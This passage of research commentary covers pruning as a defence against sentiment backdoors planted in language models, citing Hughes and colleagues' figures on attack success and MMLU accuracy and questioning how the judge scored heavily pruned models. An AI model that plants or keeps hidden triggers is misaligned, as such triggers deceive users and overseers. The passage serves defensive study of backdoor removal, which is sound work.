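Pruning removes parts of a network in the hope that the backdoor depends on fewer of them than general ability does. Hughes and colleagues found that this was not the case for sentiment. Removing half of the attention heads or layers lowered the attack's success rate from 46% to about 26%, but it also lowered MMLU accuracy from 58% to about 44%. Since guessing gives 25% on MMLU, the model lost about 42% of its score above chance, while the attack's success rate fell by about 43%.

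When Hughes and colleagues pruned the backdoored models by 90%, MMLU accuracy fell to chance, but the attack's measured success rose to between 61% and 81%. They interpret this as the backdoor surviving and sometimes growing stronger. The judge may instead have labelled the broken models' output as strongly negative whether or not it reflected the backdoor. Pruning the clean models by the same amount and scoring their answers would distinguish between these explanations.
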